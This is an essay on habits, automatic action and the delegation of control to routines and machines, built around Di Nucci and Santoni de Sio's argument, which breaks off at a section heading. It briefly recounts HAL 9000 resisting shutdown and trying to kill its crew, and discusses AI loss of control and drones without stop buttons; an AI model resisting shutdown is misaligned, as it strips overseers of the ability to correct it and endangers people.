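# When automatic routines conflict with an agent's goals: the risks of delegating action

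## Habits, scripts and conscious control: the basic ideas

People delegate much of their daily activity to habits and practised routines, which run without a decision at each step. They also delegate a growing share of other work to machines that run without step-by-step guidance. A routine usually serves the person who relies on it, but in some situations it can defeat something that person cares about. In their chapter *Who's Afraid of Robots?* (2014), Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio argued that a lack of direct and conscious control is not in principle a reason to fear machines, and that the hard task is to find the limits of what people can sustainably delegate.

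A woman moved to a flat across town last week after eight years at her old house. She leaves work meaning to drive to the flat, starts thinking about a meeting, and ends up parking outside the old house. Hennessy, Pace and colleagues (2025) open *Switching Gears*, their study of ageing and habit, with a similar mistake, in which a visitor drives to a friend's former address after the friend has moved.

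For eight years she made the same series of turns after the junction outside her office. Those turns are now a *script*, a stored sequence of steps that runs once its cue appears, without the driver deciding on each step. The junction is linked to the script by a *habit*, a tendency, built by repetition, for a cue to trigger a response whether or not the person wants the result now. If she had pictured the flat and chosen her turns because they led there, the drive would have been *goal-directed action*, which an agent chooses because of its expected result and how much the agent currently values that result. Her *general goals* are the aims, plans and values she would put first with the relevant facts in mind, and that evening they included getting home to the flat.

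She drove with little attention, but she was awake and could have taken over at any moment, so the drive was an *automatic action*. Psychiatrists and lawyers reserve *automatism* for complex behaviour in a state, such as sleepwalking, in which the person cannot take over. A learner driver has *direct conscious control*, which means she attends to the action and guides each step. The woman had given up direct control but kept *overall control*, the capacity to start, stop, correct or redesign a delegated activity without guiding each step. She could have turned round at any traffic light, or set a navigation app before leaving, but she did neither. Because she knew where she lived and the old house did not tempt her, her mistake was a *slip*, an act that departs from the agent's own intention although her judgement and resolve are sound.

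Two more terms come from research on learning. A *stored value* is an estimate of how good an action is that the agent learned from past results and does not recalculate when her aims change. The old route may have a high stored value because it got the driver home safely for years. Experimenters use *outcome devaluation* to test whether a response depends on the current worth of its result. They make the result unwanted and check whether the trained response continues. Moving house had a similar effect, since the driver no longer had a reason to go to the old address. But we cannot tell from one wrong turn whether she took it out of habit or lost track of her plan.

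### What "automatic" means

Psychologists first treated automaticity as a single property. Wu, in *Mental Action and the Threat of Automaticity*, traces the modern debate to Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin, who in 1977 described an automatic process as one that a particular input triggers without the subject's active control or attention. By that definition, no automatic process is under control. But experiments then showed that many processes thought to be automatic depend on where people direct their attention. By 1994 the social psychologist John Bargh was describing automaticity as a cluster of four features: automatic processes start without intention, run outside awareness, resist control and demand little attention. He stressed that many standard examples lack some of these features. Other reviewers listed seven, ten and thirteen contrasts between automatic and controlled processes,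 and Shiffrin eventually gave up looking for necessary and sufficient conditions.

Even ordinary actions can have some of these features without the others. The drive to the old house took little attention and each turn came quickly, with no deliberate start, yet it was easy to stop; a passenger's question might have been enough. A blink at something rushing towards the face is just as quick but very hard to stop. Bermúdez and Felletti (2021), in *Introduction*, their survey of recent philosophy of habit, add that each of these features comes in degrees. Habitual action is flexible within a narrow range of familiar circumstances. People reach for a coffee cup out of habit thousands of times, and each time the arm and the grip adjust to where the cup is. The woman presumably braked for pedestrians and kept to her lane, so her driving adapted to nearly everything except the change of address.

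Direct control also never extends to every part of an action. Someone who reaches for a glass intends to pick it up, but does not choose the acceleration of the arm or the order in which the muscles contract. Wu points out that the 1977 definition then leads to an absurd conclusion. If action requires control, automatic features have none, and every movement consists of automatic features, then nobody ever acts. He infers that a premise needs revising, and proposes that we stop equating control with attention. Whether or not that is the right revision, a person always guides some parts of an action and leaves others alone. Even a learner driver who thinks about every turn does not consciously direct her individual muscles.

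### Script, habit, skill and reflex

Writers use "script" in different senses. Roger Schank and Robert Abelson, who made the term current in the 1970s, meant a person's understanding of a stereotyped sequence of events in a well-known situation. Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002), in *Habits in Everyday Life*, quote Abelson's warning that such a script is a piece of knowledge and "not just a response program". Even in the narrower sense of a stored sequence that actually runs, a script differs from a habit. A script can be set going by a decision as well as by a habit. For example, the woman might drive the old route on purpose to collect her post. Some habits, like biting one's nails, also involve hardly any sequence.

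A habit can also exist without producing behaviour. Gardner (2024), in *What is habit and how can it be used*, separates habit from habitual behaviour and stresses that habit is only one possible influence on what a person does at a given moment. On most evenings after the move, the woman will get to the flat even though she still associates the junction with the old turn. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) similarly criticise research that treats behaviour as either entirely goal-directed or entirely insensitive to goals. New habits also take time to form. Rebar (2025), in *Most of your actions are driven by habit, not thought*, estimates about two months of once-daily repetition, while one 2021 study found a range of 4 to 335 days.

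Reflexes look like habits because both are fast and repetitive. Pollard (2002) argues in *Habits in action* that people can override a habit, for a good reason or on a whim, but cannot override a reflex. This is why it makes sense to blame a British driver who comes off the ferry at Calais and keeps driving on the left, but not someone whose leg extends when a hammer strikes the knee.

Skill is harder to separate from habit. The best-known attempt, by the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, does not quite work. He thought that a habit produces one uniform response, stamped in by drill, whereas a skill is an intelligent capacity that its owner exercises with care. Bermúdez and Felletti object that habits also adapt to circumstances, as the coffee cup shows, and that experts do not always attend to what they are doing. They find more promise in Christos Douskos's proposal that a habit is a tendency to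 meet a familiar situation in one well-practised way, without attention. A skill, on his account, is a capacity to meet a range of situations in ways that further the agent's goals, and it needs attention to find the right response. The woman had the skill to drive anywhere in the city, but her habit was to drive one route to one place.

### Four modes of agency

These distinctions concern what produces an action. In *Doing without deliberation*, Levy and Bayne (2004) instead sort actions by the state of the person acting and describe four modes of agency.

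In *deliberative agency* a person weighs reasons in the light of her values and beliefs, like an employee who spends weeks considering whether to defraud her firm. In *conscious agency* the person knows what she is doing and why, but doesn't weigh reasons in this way. In one example, Janice is walking down a dark alley at night when she hears a cry for help and runs towards it; with time to reflect, she would have chosen something less risky. In *automatic agency* the person is fully conscious but hardly conscious of the action, like an experienced driver on a familiar road. In *automatistic agency* the person lacks full consciousness of what she is doing, as in sleepwalking, or has lost control over one kind of action only. For example, patients with anarchic hand syndrome are awake and lucid, but one of their hands reaches for cups or opens doors without their direction, and some have to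 hold it down with the other.

Levy and Bayne leave open whether these are four separate states or four points on a continuum. One of their examples, a driver who swerves to miss a child he was barely aware of before he acted, seems to fall between two of them. They distinguish automatic from automatistic agency more firmly, by how the agent responds to an obstacle. Automatic agents usually return to conscious control when they meet one. For example, drivers who encounter unexpected road conditions immediately notice what they are doing. A sleepwalker who meets an obstacle becomes confused and is no better able to take control.

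By that test, the woman who drove to her old house was acting automatically, because a diversion sign would have made her pay attention. But this kind of readiness is limited because it depends on something unexpected happening, and nothing unexpected happened on the old route. Only her reason for being there had changed, and nothing she could see on the road showed this.

### Why agents delegate at all

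People let routines run despite that risk mainly because attention is scarce. Many psychologists now divide mental processes into fast, automatic ones and slow ones that rely heavily on working memory, the small store that holds information in mind during reasoning. Schlosser, in *Dual-system theory and the role of consciousness in intentional action*, favours the view that the fast processes supply a default response, which the slow ones sometimes override. On one formulation he cites, they do so only when difficulty, novelty and motivation combine, so most behaviour follows the default. Schlosser thinks such behaviour can still be intentional, because an automatic act can inherit its intentional character from the way the person formed the habit.

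In BBC Science Focus' *Your brain runs on autopilot most of the time*, the psychologist Benjamin Gardner calls the prospect of living without such defaults "almost paralysing". Rebar says that someone who had to deliberate about when to shower would have less capacity left for preparing the afternoon's presentation. Sometimes people use the freed attention for another part of the same activity. Wu describes practising a difficult left-hand arpeggio on the piano until the hand plays it automatically, so that he can concentrate on the right hand and play the whole passage as he intends. The claim that delegation can increase a person's control is based on cases like this.

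Repeating a tried response is also faster. To choose an action by its expected result, a person has to predict what each option would lead to, which takes time and effort. Bermúdez and Felletti, following the philosophers Elisabeth Pacherie and Myrto Mylopoulos, describe the choice as a trade-off between efficiency and flexibility. The tried response is quick and takes little effort, while prediction works better when circumstances have changed. For eight years, the woman's old route saved her time and effort, and she had little need for flexibility.

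### How much of daily life is habitual

Early estimates of how much human behaviour is automatic were guesses. William James told teachers in 1899 that at least 99 per cent of human activity was automatic and habitual. Schlosser reports that, a century later, the psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues estimated that people consciously control only about 5 per cent of their behaviour.

To estimate how much everyday behaviour is habitual, Wood and colleagues gave students at Texas A&M University a watch that chimed every hour and asked them to write down what they were doing and thinking when it chimed. A behaviour counted as a habit if the student did it "just about every day" and usually in the same place. In the first study, 70 students kept the diary for a day and listed one behaviour at a time; 35% of the entries were habits. In the second, 209 students kept it for two days and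 could list several behaviours at once. The share rose to 43%, probably because people who can list only one behaviour tend to choose the one that needs their attention. Neal, Wood and Quinn (2006), in *Habits a repeat performance*, later reported a figure of about 45% for diary studies that included people from outside the university.

The students' thoughts were the more telling part of the diaries, because repeating an action in one place does not prove that it is automatic. In the first study, students were thinking about something else during 60% of habitual behaviours and 29% of other behaviours. The gap was narrower in the second study, at 51% and 36%. Students were thinking about what they were doing in at least 40% of the habitual cases, which suggests that people check on their habits now and then.

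Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *How habitual is everyday life?*, measured automaticity directly by sending 105 people in Britain and Australia six prompts a day for a week. Participants reported what they were doing, whether they had started it without conscious thought, whether they were carrying it out automatically, and whether they had meant to do it. Starting and carrying out an activity need separate measures because a runner may go out every evening without deciding to and still have to work at the running. In the study, exercise was started by habit more often than other activities but carried out by habit less often.

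Habit started 65% of the behaviours. People carried out 88% at least partly by habit, and 76% matched their intentions. The two teams measured different things, so the rise from 43% to 65% does not mean that life has become more habitual since 2002. Wood and colleagues counted behaviours repeated in stable surroundings, whereas Rebar and colleagues counted behaviours that people reported doing without thought, whatever the cause. A habit in the full sense needs both. Almost any activity has some part that runs smoothly from practice, so the 88% is less striking than it looks. The sample was also small and mostly women, and the volunteers had to report on processes that people may not observe well in themselves.

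Habit and intention often overlap. The University of Surrey's *Our actions are dictated by “autopilot”, not choice, finds new study* (2025) reports that 46% of all behaviours were both started by habit and in line with what the person intended. According to a summary by Silicon Canals, about 17% of behaviours were habitual but not intended, and 30% were intended but not habitual. The overlap is not surprising, because people mostly build habits by repeating things they wanted to do.

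However, the 17% is not the rate at which habits defeat people's goals. Much of it may be harmless, like picking up a phone with no plan either way. The survey would also probably have missed the woman driving to her old house. If her phone had buzzed halfway there, she would have reported that she was driving home and that she meant to.

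## The argument that giving up direct control is usually safe

If people carry out most of their daily activities at least partly by habit, they spend much of the day without direct conscious control and usually come to no harm. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio ask why the same lack of control should frighten us in machines. Their chapter begins with HAL 9000, the computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. At first HAL does the crew's work faster and better than they could, but later it malfunctions, resists their attempt to switch it off and tries to kill them. Writers on military robots are similarly divided. Some expect the robots to spare soldiers and civilians, while others are appalled that anyone would delegate killing at all.

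Their argument has four premises:

1. Delegation is normal in human action. People leave even very important tasks to processes in their own bodies that they do not consciously direct, and they have good reasons to do so.
2. Control is a capacity. A person can have it without doing any controlling, and can do a lot of controlling without having it.
3. Someone who hands over the activity of controlling can therefore keep the capacity, and may even improve it.
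4. This is equally true whether she hands the activity to her own body or to a machine.

They conclude that a lack of direct and conscious control is not, in principle, a reason to fear machines. But they accept that automation can carry unacceptable risks, especially in war, and they describe two kinds of risk that make direct conscious control preferable.

### Delegation and competence

Delegation saves attention, and Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio argue that it is also usually a sign of skill. A tennis player stops looking at her racket because she has become better at tennis. She gives up direct control of one task because she has more control over the whole game, which they say is only superficially paradoxical.

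Attention can even spoil a practised action. *Mindlessness* (Di Nucci, 2013) describes a study in which the psychologist Sian Beilock and her colleagues told golfers either to concentrate on their swing or to count tones from a recorder. Concentrating on the swing made experts play worse and novices play better. In a related study, experts played better under time pressure than without it. Di Nucci infers that whether thinking helps depends on a person's training, not on what she wants or has in mind at the time. This works well for a golfer, whose aim is the same in every round, but less well for someone whose aims have changed since she trained.

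People also delegate without being competent. Someone who has typed with two fingers for thirty years has a strong habit but no great skill. With machines, commercial pressure is a further problem. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio grant in a footnote that an organisation might automate its lights because of market pressure, even if the new system is no more effective or reliable than a switch. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a similar worry about AI, that people hand over important decisions because of competitive pressure and strong trust in the systems. The International AI Safety Report classes this as passive loss of control. These cases don't refute the argument, which requires only that people *can* delegate without losing control. But they do mean that an organisation's decision to automate a task is weak evidence that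 the machine does it well.

### Control without controlling

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio use two examples to separate control from the activity of controlling. They suggest that a security guard who watches the entrance to a bank all night, without knowing that robbers are breaking in from underneath, is controlling but does not have control. Likewise, someone who cannot play tennis cannot control his shot, however carefully he watches the ball and his arm.

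The tennis example is the more convincing of the two. The paper acknowledges that people may disagree about the guard, and one could say that she did control the entrance but had not been given control over the ground below. Either way, her vigilance did not protect the bank because she directed it at the wrong place.

More importantly for the argument, people can have control over an action without actively controlling it. When we walk, we do nothing extra to control our steps, because our mastery of walking already gives us control over them. The authors quote Gilbert Ryle's contrast between a person on a pavement, who does not mind his steps, and a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in a high wind in the dark, who thinks about what he is doing and is ready for emergencies. They take the mountaineer to be the exception that confirms how little attention walking normally needs. He also illustrates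 that competence includes knowing when to start paying attention again, a skill that walking on a pavement does not test.

A clearer example is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1978 case of a driver coasting downhill. Gravity alone moves the car, and the driver never intervenes because he is satisfied with its speed and direction. Frankfurt says the movement is still under the driver's *guidance*, because he is prepared to intervene if necessary and is in a position to do so more or less effectively. Di Nucci (2013) builds on the example in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*. He wants to define action in terms of control, and the definition would be circular if control were itself something we do, so he needs a passive form of control like this one. He suggests that the related notion of "guidance control", from the debate on free will, could be used to develop the idea. Santoni de Sio and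 van den Hoven (2018) later based their account of human control over weapons on guidance control, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

Frankfurt's two conditions can fail separately. A driver who has fallen asleep is not prepared to intervene, even if his brakes work. If the brakes fail while he is alert, he is no longer in a position to stop the car.

Both conditions can also hold while the car goes to the wrong place. Frankfurt explains guidance in terms of adjustments that compensate for anything that would otherwise interfere with the course of the behaviour. If a lorry had blocked her lane, the woman driving to her old house would have steered round it and carried on. These adjustments would only have helped her reach the wrong destination.

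### The office lights and the drone

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio apply the same distinction to machines, using the example of a university corridor where the lights come on when someone walks through the door. Members of the department no longer operate a switch, but the authors argue that they have not lost control of the lighting, because they have only outsourced the activity. They may even have gained control over their energy use, since people are lazy and forget to turn lights off. The authors distinguish a strong claim, that outsourcing may produce more control, from a weak one, that it need not produce less, and their argument requires only the weak claim.

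The department must keep overall control. Its members have that control if they chose the lights at a meeting and could reverse the decision at another. If university administrators imposed the lights and the members have no say, they lack control, no matter how much they like the result.

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio argue that people can have some control over the lights even without a button that returns them to manual operation. In their example, a visitor reasonably complains that a different system would use less energy. Her hosts could hardly reply that they had no control because there was no button. They would have to admit some control and offer to raise her complaint at the next meeting.

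This reply depends on a condition stated in a footnote. We are inclined to say that the department has control partly because its members use the lights and are happy with them. The example therefore assumes that the machine already serves its users' purposes, so we can learn little from it about a machine that has begun to work against them.

In their next, less reassuring example, a political leader approves the use of autonomous drones that have no stop button. The authors think she may be responsible for what the drones do but no longer controls them. She can remain responsible because she controlled the decision to approve them and could reasonably have expected what followed. People can also control something without being to blame for it, when their actions are justified.

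Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio say that exact criteria for control are hard to establish and may depend on the context. The most plausible reason that a drone needs a stop button and the lights do not is the amount of harm that can happen before anyone intervenes. Lights that stay on until the next department meeting waste some electricity, but a drone that is attacking the wrong people may kill them before a government has met to discuss it.

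### How much overall control includes

Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, makes the idea of overall control more precise. He observes that control can be direct, as when a driver turns the wheel, or indirect, as when a passenger asks a chauffeur to turn. It can also be more or less robust: a skilled driver keeps control in bad weather and when she is tired, while a weaker one may need a clear day. Nyholm then lists five dimensions of control:

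- whether the thing follows a person's values, wishes or instructions
- how well she understands it
- whether she can monitor it
- how precisely and easily she can intervene
- whether she can change or stop it

Different people may hold different parts of this control, and each part comes in degrees.

The department can change its lights, although slowly. The political leader may understand her drones and watch them on a screen, but she cannot stop them. The woman driving to her old house could steer or stop, but she was not monitoring her route, which no longer led where she wanted to go.

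Under a broader definition, that mismatch is itself a loss of control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They compare a person who controls only the means to a farmer who has a great harvest but stays hungry because he cannot cook. On their account, an agent in control must be able to set and reset goals. She needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to deal with disturbances. The goals of the subsystems she relies on must also fit her higher goals.

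Much of this supports the 2014 argument. Chin and colleagues say that people could keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI systems, and that losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. But they also count a poor fit between goals as one way to lose control. If the corridor lights kept going out while people were still using the corridor, the department would by this definition have lost some control over its lighting, even if it could vote to remove the system next month.

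The disagreement affects whether Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio are right to say that there is nothing to be afraid of as long as we maintain control over the whole system. If overall control is only the capacity to intervene, their claim is too strong, because the harm may come before anyone intervenes. If it also includes reliably getting what we want, the claim is true almost by definition. But we would then have to find out whether we have that kind of control, which is hard for a person who has stopped paying attention.

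### Whether bodies and machines are alike

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio answer two objections to comparing an autonomous drone with learning to walk or typing a PIN. The first is that people know their own bodies in a way that they cannot know a machine. The second is that nothing inside a person can short-circuit and fly off, as a drone can.

On knowledge, they first doubt that anyone can draw a principled line between the body and outside technology. Their example is Neil Harbisson, an artist with an antenna implanted in his skull that lets him hear colours. It is hard to say whether the antenna is part of him or a device he uses. But one hard case shows only that the boundary is blurred, and a leg and a drone may still be on opposite sides of it.

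Their better reply is that people are often ignorant about themselves. They mention Freudian slips and experiments on priming, in which exposure to a word or image affects later behaviour without the person noticing. For example, John Bargh and two colleagues reported in 1996 that people walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age. Other laboratories later failed to reproduce this and other priming results. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio knew of the controversy and claimed only that if the priming research is sound, people do not always know what is influencing them. They add that little in their argument depends on this research, which seems right because everyday slips support the same conclusion.

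They go further and claim that we have the same kind of access to the facts about priming as to a drone's user manual. We can read about either, but that only tells us how the mechanism works in general, and people also get constant feedback from their own bodies. Someone reaching for a glass in the dark can feel where her arm is, while a drone operator has to rely on instruments. The objection about self-knowledge therefore keeps some force for movements. It has much less force for whether a routine still serves a person's aims, since she can't tell that from sensations in her arm or leg.

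The authors point out that bodies malfunction too, and that machines may fail more predictably because people designed them. The second claim is more plausible for office lights than for systems that learn. Nyholm notes that some AI systems are "black boxes" because we cannot fully understand the patterns in their neural networks.

*Agentic Loafing*, a paper on AI in healthcare, presents the opacity of AI systems as a problem for the whole theory of delegation. Classical theory assumes that people who delegate can monitor their delegates, punish them when they stray, and delegate more to those who share their objectives. The US Congress can cut an agency's funding, for example, and appeal judges can reverse a trial judge's decision. But a hospital cannot follow the reasoning of an opaque AI system or hold it professionally accountable, and the system lacks the staff's concern for patients.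 The paper warns that users may then accept the system's outputs uncritically.

However, we also cannot inspect the workings of a habit by introspection, threaten it with dismissal or choose one that cares about our plans. In these respects an opaque machine is more like a habit than an employee. This supports the parallel between bodies and machines but makes it less reassuring. People can rely on a human assistant, but not on a habit or a simple automatic system, to check whether they still want the usual thing done.

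The paper also considers whether office lights are too simple to tell us anything about robots. It then discusses a much harder human case. Kenneth Parks, a Canadian, killed his mother-in-law, and a court acquitted him because he was sleepwalking at the time. Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci (2018) later returned to his case.

### The control paradox

In *The Control Paradox*, Di Nucci (2020) extended the argument to self-driving cars, medical algorithms, video refereeing in football and democratic politics. People often introduce a new technology to increase their control over a task, and then fear that they are losing control to it. Similarly, voters delegate power to representatives to be governed better, but some come to feel powerless, which Di Nucci thinks may help to explain populism.

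Di Nucci states the paradox in a sentence from his book, quoted in *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* (Constantinescu, 2025): "in order to increase (or improve) control, we must cede it". He still thinks that people who delegate successfully remain in control without directly controlling anything. But he also writes that trying to gain more and better control raises the risk of losing it. Because the gain and the risk have the same source, delegating for good reasons does not by itself remove the risk.

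Constantinescu explains the exchange by separating *process control* from *outcome control*. She discusses avatars that use generative AI to represent a real person, online or as a robot. If an avatar translates its user's lecture live, the user gains control over the outcome because she can reach an audience she could not otherwise address, but she gives up control over the process that produces the words. Constantinescu thinks this gives us substantive reasons to doubt whether the user is responsible for everything her avatar does. She would still hold a user responsible under certain conditions, which concern the user's understanding, how far the system has been tailored to her, her right to veto, and her control over the outcome.

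The translated lecture also shows how losing process control can undermine control over the outcome. A lecturer who does not speak the audience's language cannot tell whether the translation is right, so she would not know when to stop the avatar, even though she could do so at any moment.

### When direct control is preferable

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio prefer direct conscious control in two cases. The first is when we have reason to think that the scripts behind our less than fully conscious behaviour "may be in contrast with our general goals". The second is when we have reason to fear that outside agents will take over our behaviour while we are not in conscious control and turn it against our best interest.

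An outside agent can take over even when the script is a good one. A bank customer who types her password without thinking has a useful routine, but a fraudster can exploit it by copying the bank's login page. An intruder may likewise seize control of a drone that works exactly as its designers intended. Frankfurt's ideas suggest that someone could lose control before the intruder does anything. In a 1969 example, he imagined a person who acts on his own decision while somebody else stands ready to force the same choice if he wavers. Frankfurt thought that this person was morally responsible although he could not have done otherwise. Di Nucci argues that the example conflicts with Frankfurt's later account of guidance and fails if we accept that account. If acting requires the power to intervene, it matters that someone else has removed that power, even if the person never tries to use it.

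A person's own routine can conflict with her goals without any intruder, even when it runs exactly as she learned it. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio's condition covers a *possible* conflict, and almost any script could conflict with someone's goals in some situation. A person who took direct control whenever she could imagine such a situation would lose the benefits of delegation, and an expert golfer who did this would also play worse. So she has to judge how likely the conflict is and how much harm it would do.

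The agent also has to make that judgement in time. If the woman who moved house had thought of her new address at the junction, she would have taken the other road and hardly needed a rule about when to take control. The rule is more useful before she starts the car.

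## What it means for a routine to conflict with an agent's goals

A routine conflicts with an agent's goals when completing its script in her present situation would set back something she would put first if she had the relevant facts in mind. This definition is a more exact version of Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio's idea of scripts that contrast with our general goals.

By this definition, the woman who had moved house faced a conflict as soon as she reached the junction, although nothing had gone wrong yet. It matters that she would have put the flat first, because nearly every action sets back some goal. Driving there would have used petrol, but she cared more about getting home.

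In the phrase "with the relevant facts in mind", the relevant facts are only those that would move the agent because of something she already cares about. Velleman (1996), in *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, examines a similar idea, that a reason for someone to act must be a true consideration that would sway him if he thought about it rationally. He discusses Christine Korsgaard's point that when a consideration leaves someone unmoved, either it is no reason for him or he has not thought about it rationally. Without the limit, an observer could always choose the second explanation and claim that everybody's true goals were the ones the observer approved of.

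### Intentions, plans and values

It is less clear what "puts first" means, because a person's intention, her long-term plans and her values can call for different actions. In *Habitual Actions and Intentionality*, Felletti (2023) describes Evelyn, who decides one Sunday to take bus 54 to a park outside the city but out of habit boards bus 32, which takes her to work. This is plainly a conflict if we go by her present intention.

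But suppose Evelyn also has a rule of working on the Sunday before a deadline, and she forgot about a deadline on Tuesday when she planned her trip. If we go by that rule, bus 32 is taking her to the right place, and her mistake was deciding to go to the park.

The best-known theory of such plans comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. *Segmented Agency* (Millgram, 2013) sets out this theory in order to criticise it. For Bratman, a plan controls conduct in a stable way, and someone who has adopted one needs a special reason to reconsider it. A policy is an open-ended plan for a type of case, like Evelyn's rule about deadlines. Some policies also regulate a person's other motives by settling how much each should count when she deliberates. A recruitment committee does something similar if it decides to give great weight to an applicant's field and none to rank. Bratman thinks these higher-order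 policies represent the person's own standpoint because they connect her decisions over many years.

Now suppose that Evelyn, if she thought about it calmly, would say that her job has crowded out everything else she values. Bus 32 is then also the wrong bus by the values she endorses on reflection. A routine can conflict with those values even when it fits both her intention and her plan. On an ordinary Tuesday, going to work is both what she intends and what she has planned, and the bus takes her there. But if she would conclude on reflection that she is wasting her life in this job, her commute conflicts with her values every morning.

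None of the three standards is reliable alone. People form intentions in a hurry, as Evelyn did when she forgot the deadline. They also adopt many policies only because they need some policy. Millgram imagines a department that resolves to ignore candidates' strengths in history. Its members may comply without believing that those strengths are irrelevant. And we often have to guess what someone would endorse on reflection, since she may never have reflected on the matter.

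Under this definition, the agent ranks her own goals. If a friend at the bus stop reminded Evelyn of the park, the deadline and her doubts about the job, her choice of bus would settle which goal she puts first. This is closest to the standard of reflective values, although it requires only a minute's thought rather than a judgment about her whole life.

### Where conflicts come from

Some conflicts arise because the situation has changed. The British driver who keeps left at Calais still wants to drive safely, but traffic there keeps right. Others arise because the aim has changed. A man who became a vegetarian last week orders his usual bacon sandwich at the same café, perhaps because the order still has a high stored value from years of good breakfasts.

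The woman who moved house could belong to either group, depending on whether she had been aiming to get home, in which case her situation changed, or to reach a particular address, in which case her aim changed. The distinction is more useful for working out how an agent might discover the conflict than for classifying cases. A changed situation often provides a warning, such as a lorry coming straight at the driver, but a changed aim may not.

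In other cases the routine never served the agent's goals, because it was badly learned. Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, mentions people who hold liberal views but cross the road when a person of a different race appears. Suppose a woman does this although she sincerely believes in treating people equally. The cue is the stranger's appearance and the response is to cross. She may have learned this routine as a child, from the way a parent gripped her hand or from years of crime reports, long before she had any views about equality.

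Psychologists call such responses *implicit bias*, the tendency to evaluate people quickly by social stereotypes, often without noticing. *Intelligent Automaticity in Moral Judgment and Decision-Making* (Ferrin, 2016) reports the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's summary of this research, including the finding that many people immediately judge a Black face to be more dangerous than a white one. Haidt also cites studies in which students who saw an instructor for six seconds tended to rate him much as students did after a whole semester. First impressions might be accurate, or they might influence how people interpret what they see later. People also expect someone attractive to be kind, which suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right. Researchers still dispute how well tests of implicit bias predict what a particular person will do, but the example only requires that some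 people respond in this way.

Experience is unlikely to correct the response. The driver who takes the wrong route discovers the mistake on arriving at the wrong house. The woman who crosses the road harms the stranger by avoiding him, but she gets home safely and may even feel that crossing worked. Because she never passes him, she never learns that he was harmless.

Her case also shows why the present intention is too narrow a standard. She intends to walk home, and crossing the road doesn't stop her. She probably has no policy about which pavement to use. Crossing conflicts only with her belief in equal treatment, which she would put first if she noticed what she was doing. If she were a convinced racist, there would be no conflict, but crossing would be no less insulting to the stranger. So whether a routine conflicts with its owner's goals is a separate question from whether it is morally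 acceptable.

People need not distrust everything they absorbed from others without thinking. Ferrin argues that good moral intuitions can also develop from values that people acquire and hold implicitly. In her example, Debbie says immediately that the war in Afghanistan is wrong but cannot say why, while her husband reaches the same verdict and gives his reasons. Ferrin holds that a good moral judgement does not require conscious reflection. If she is right, the road-crosser's response is faulty because of its content, not because of how she learned it. However, a prejudice can feel just as obvious as a sound intuition.

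Levy and Bayne point out that people can be culpable for forming a habit recklessly, because they ought to consider the circumstances that might trigger it. This applies to an adult who practises a dangerous way of driving, but hardly to a child who absorbs a prejudice. The child may still have a duty to try to overcome the prejudice once she notices it.

### Other ways to end up at the wrong house

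The woman outside her old house could have arrived there for reasons that have little to do with habit.

Suppose she had thought at the junction that she really ought to go to the flat, where a plumber was waiting, but had turned off anyway for one last look at the garden. This would have been *weakness of will*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* describes as acting freely and intentionally against one's better judgement. The philosopher Richard Holton proposed instead that weak-willed people revise their resolutions too readily. *What in the world is weakness of will?*, which he co-wrote, says it was rash to claim that this is the term's only ordinary meaning, but keeps the two ideas distinct.

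Her actual mistake fits neither account, because she did not judge the old house worse and choose it anyway, nor did she revise her intention to go to the flat. Felletti makes a similar point about Evelyn. She would have been irrational if she had intended to take both buses, because the plans were incompatible, but it is more likely that she was distracted. A slip can still turn into weakness of will. If the driver notices halfway that she is on the wrong road and carries on because turning round is a nuisance, she can no longer blame her habit.

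She might also have changed her mind and decided to collect her post from the old house first. The old route would then have served her new priority, and there would have been no conflict. Holton's theory also allows for this. *Weakness of will as intention-violation* (2007) explains that he counts a revised intention as weakness only when the person should not have revised it.

False belief is harder to separate from conflict, because the two can occur together. *Moral Worth: You Can't Have it Both Ways*, a later paper by Arpaly, describes Eve, who gives Sasha poison believing that it is vitamins. Suppose that Eve hands him a pill every morning and someone has switched the bottles. Her routine now conflicts with her goals, because she would put Sasha's life first if she knew. But her false belief explains the harm. Even under direct conscious control, she would have handed him the same pill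 unless she had thought to check the bottle.

In a case of *compulsion*, knowing the facts and paying attention are not enough to keep an agent from acting against their goals. The standard example is Harry Frankfurt's unwilling addict, which *Frankfurt's Theory* summarises. He desires the drug, but he also has a *second-order volition*, a wish about which of his desires should move him to act. He does not want the desire for the drug to move him, but it does. Felletti distinguishes habits from addictions because a habit involves no strong urge and no painful symptoms when the person abstains. Once the driver remembered the flat, she could have gone there without any struggle.

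### Tim, Janice and Neil

Levy and Bayne describe three people who act before they have time to deliberate, and their cases help test the definition. Tim drives his new Volvo into an embankment when a child runs out in front of it. He damages a car he presumably values, but he would put the child's life first, so his reaction doesn't conflict with his goals. Levy and Bayne think the reaction may be hardwired rather than acquired, in which case it isn't a habit either.

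The case of Janice, who runs down a dark alley towards a cry for help, is more difficult. Levy and Bayne suggest that she may be acting against her own standing policy. Her response would then conflict with her goals if goals are plans, but not if they are present intentions, since at that moment she means to help. The definition depends on what she would put first if she had all the facts in mind, and it does not clearly settle the case because Janice may not know what that is. She might say afterwards that she was not herself and would never take such a risk, but Levy and Bayne think she could be wrong, and that what she did may reflect her character more accurately than what she says about it.

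Neil sees the man in front of him drop a fifty-dollar bill and pockets it before thinking about what to do. His response conflicts with his goals if he would put honesty before fifty dollars, but not if he would be pleased with himself, though he would still deserve blame. Following the philosopher Bernard Williams, Levy and Bayne add that we might fault Neil for needing to deliberate, because a good person would have returned the money without thinking. On that view, Neil's problem is a badly trained response, and more reflection would only compensate for it.

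### Huckleberry Finn

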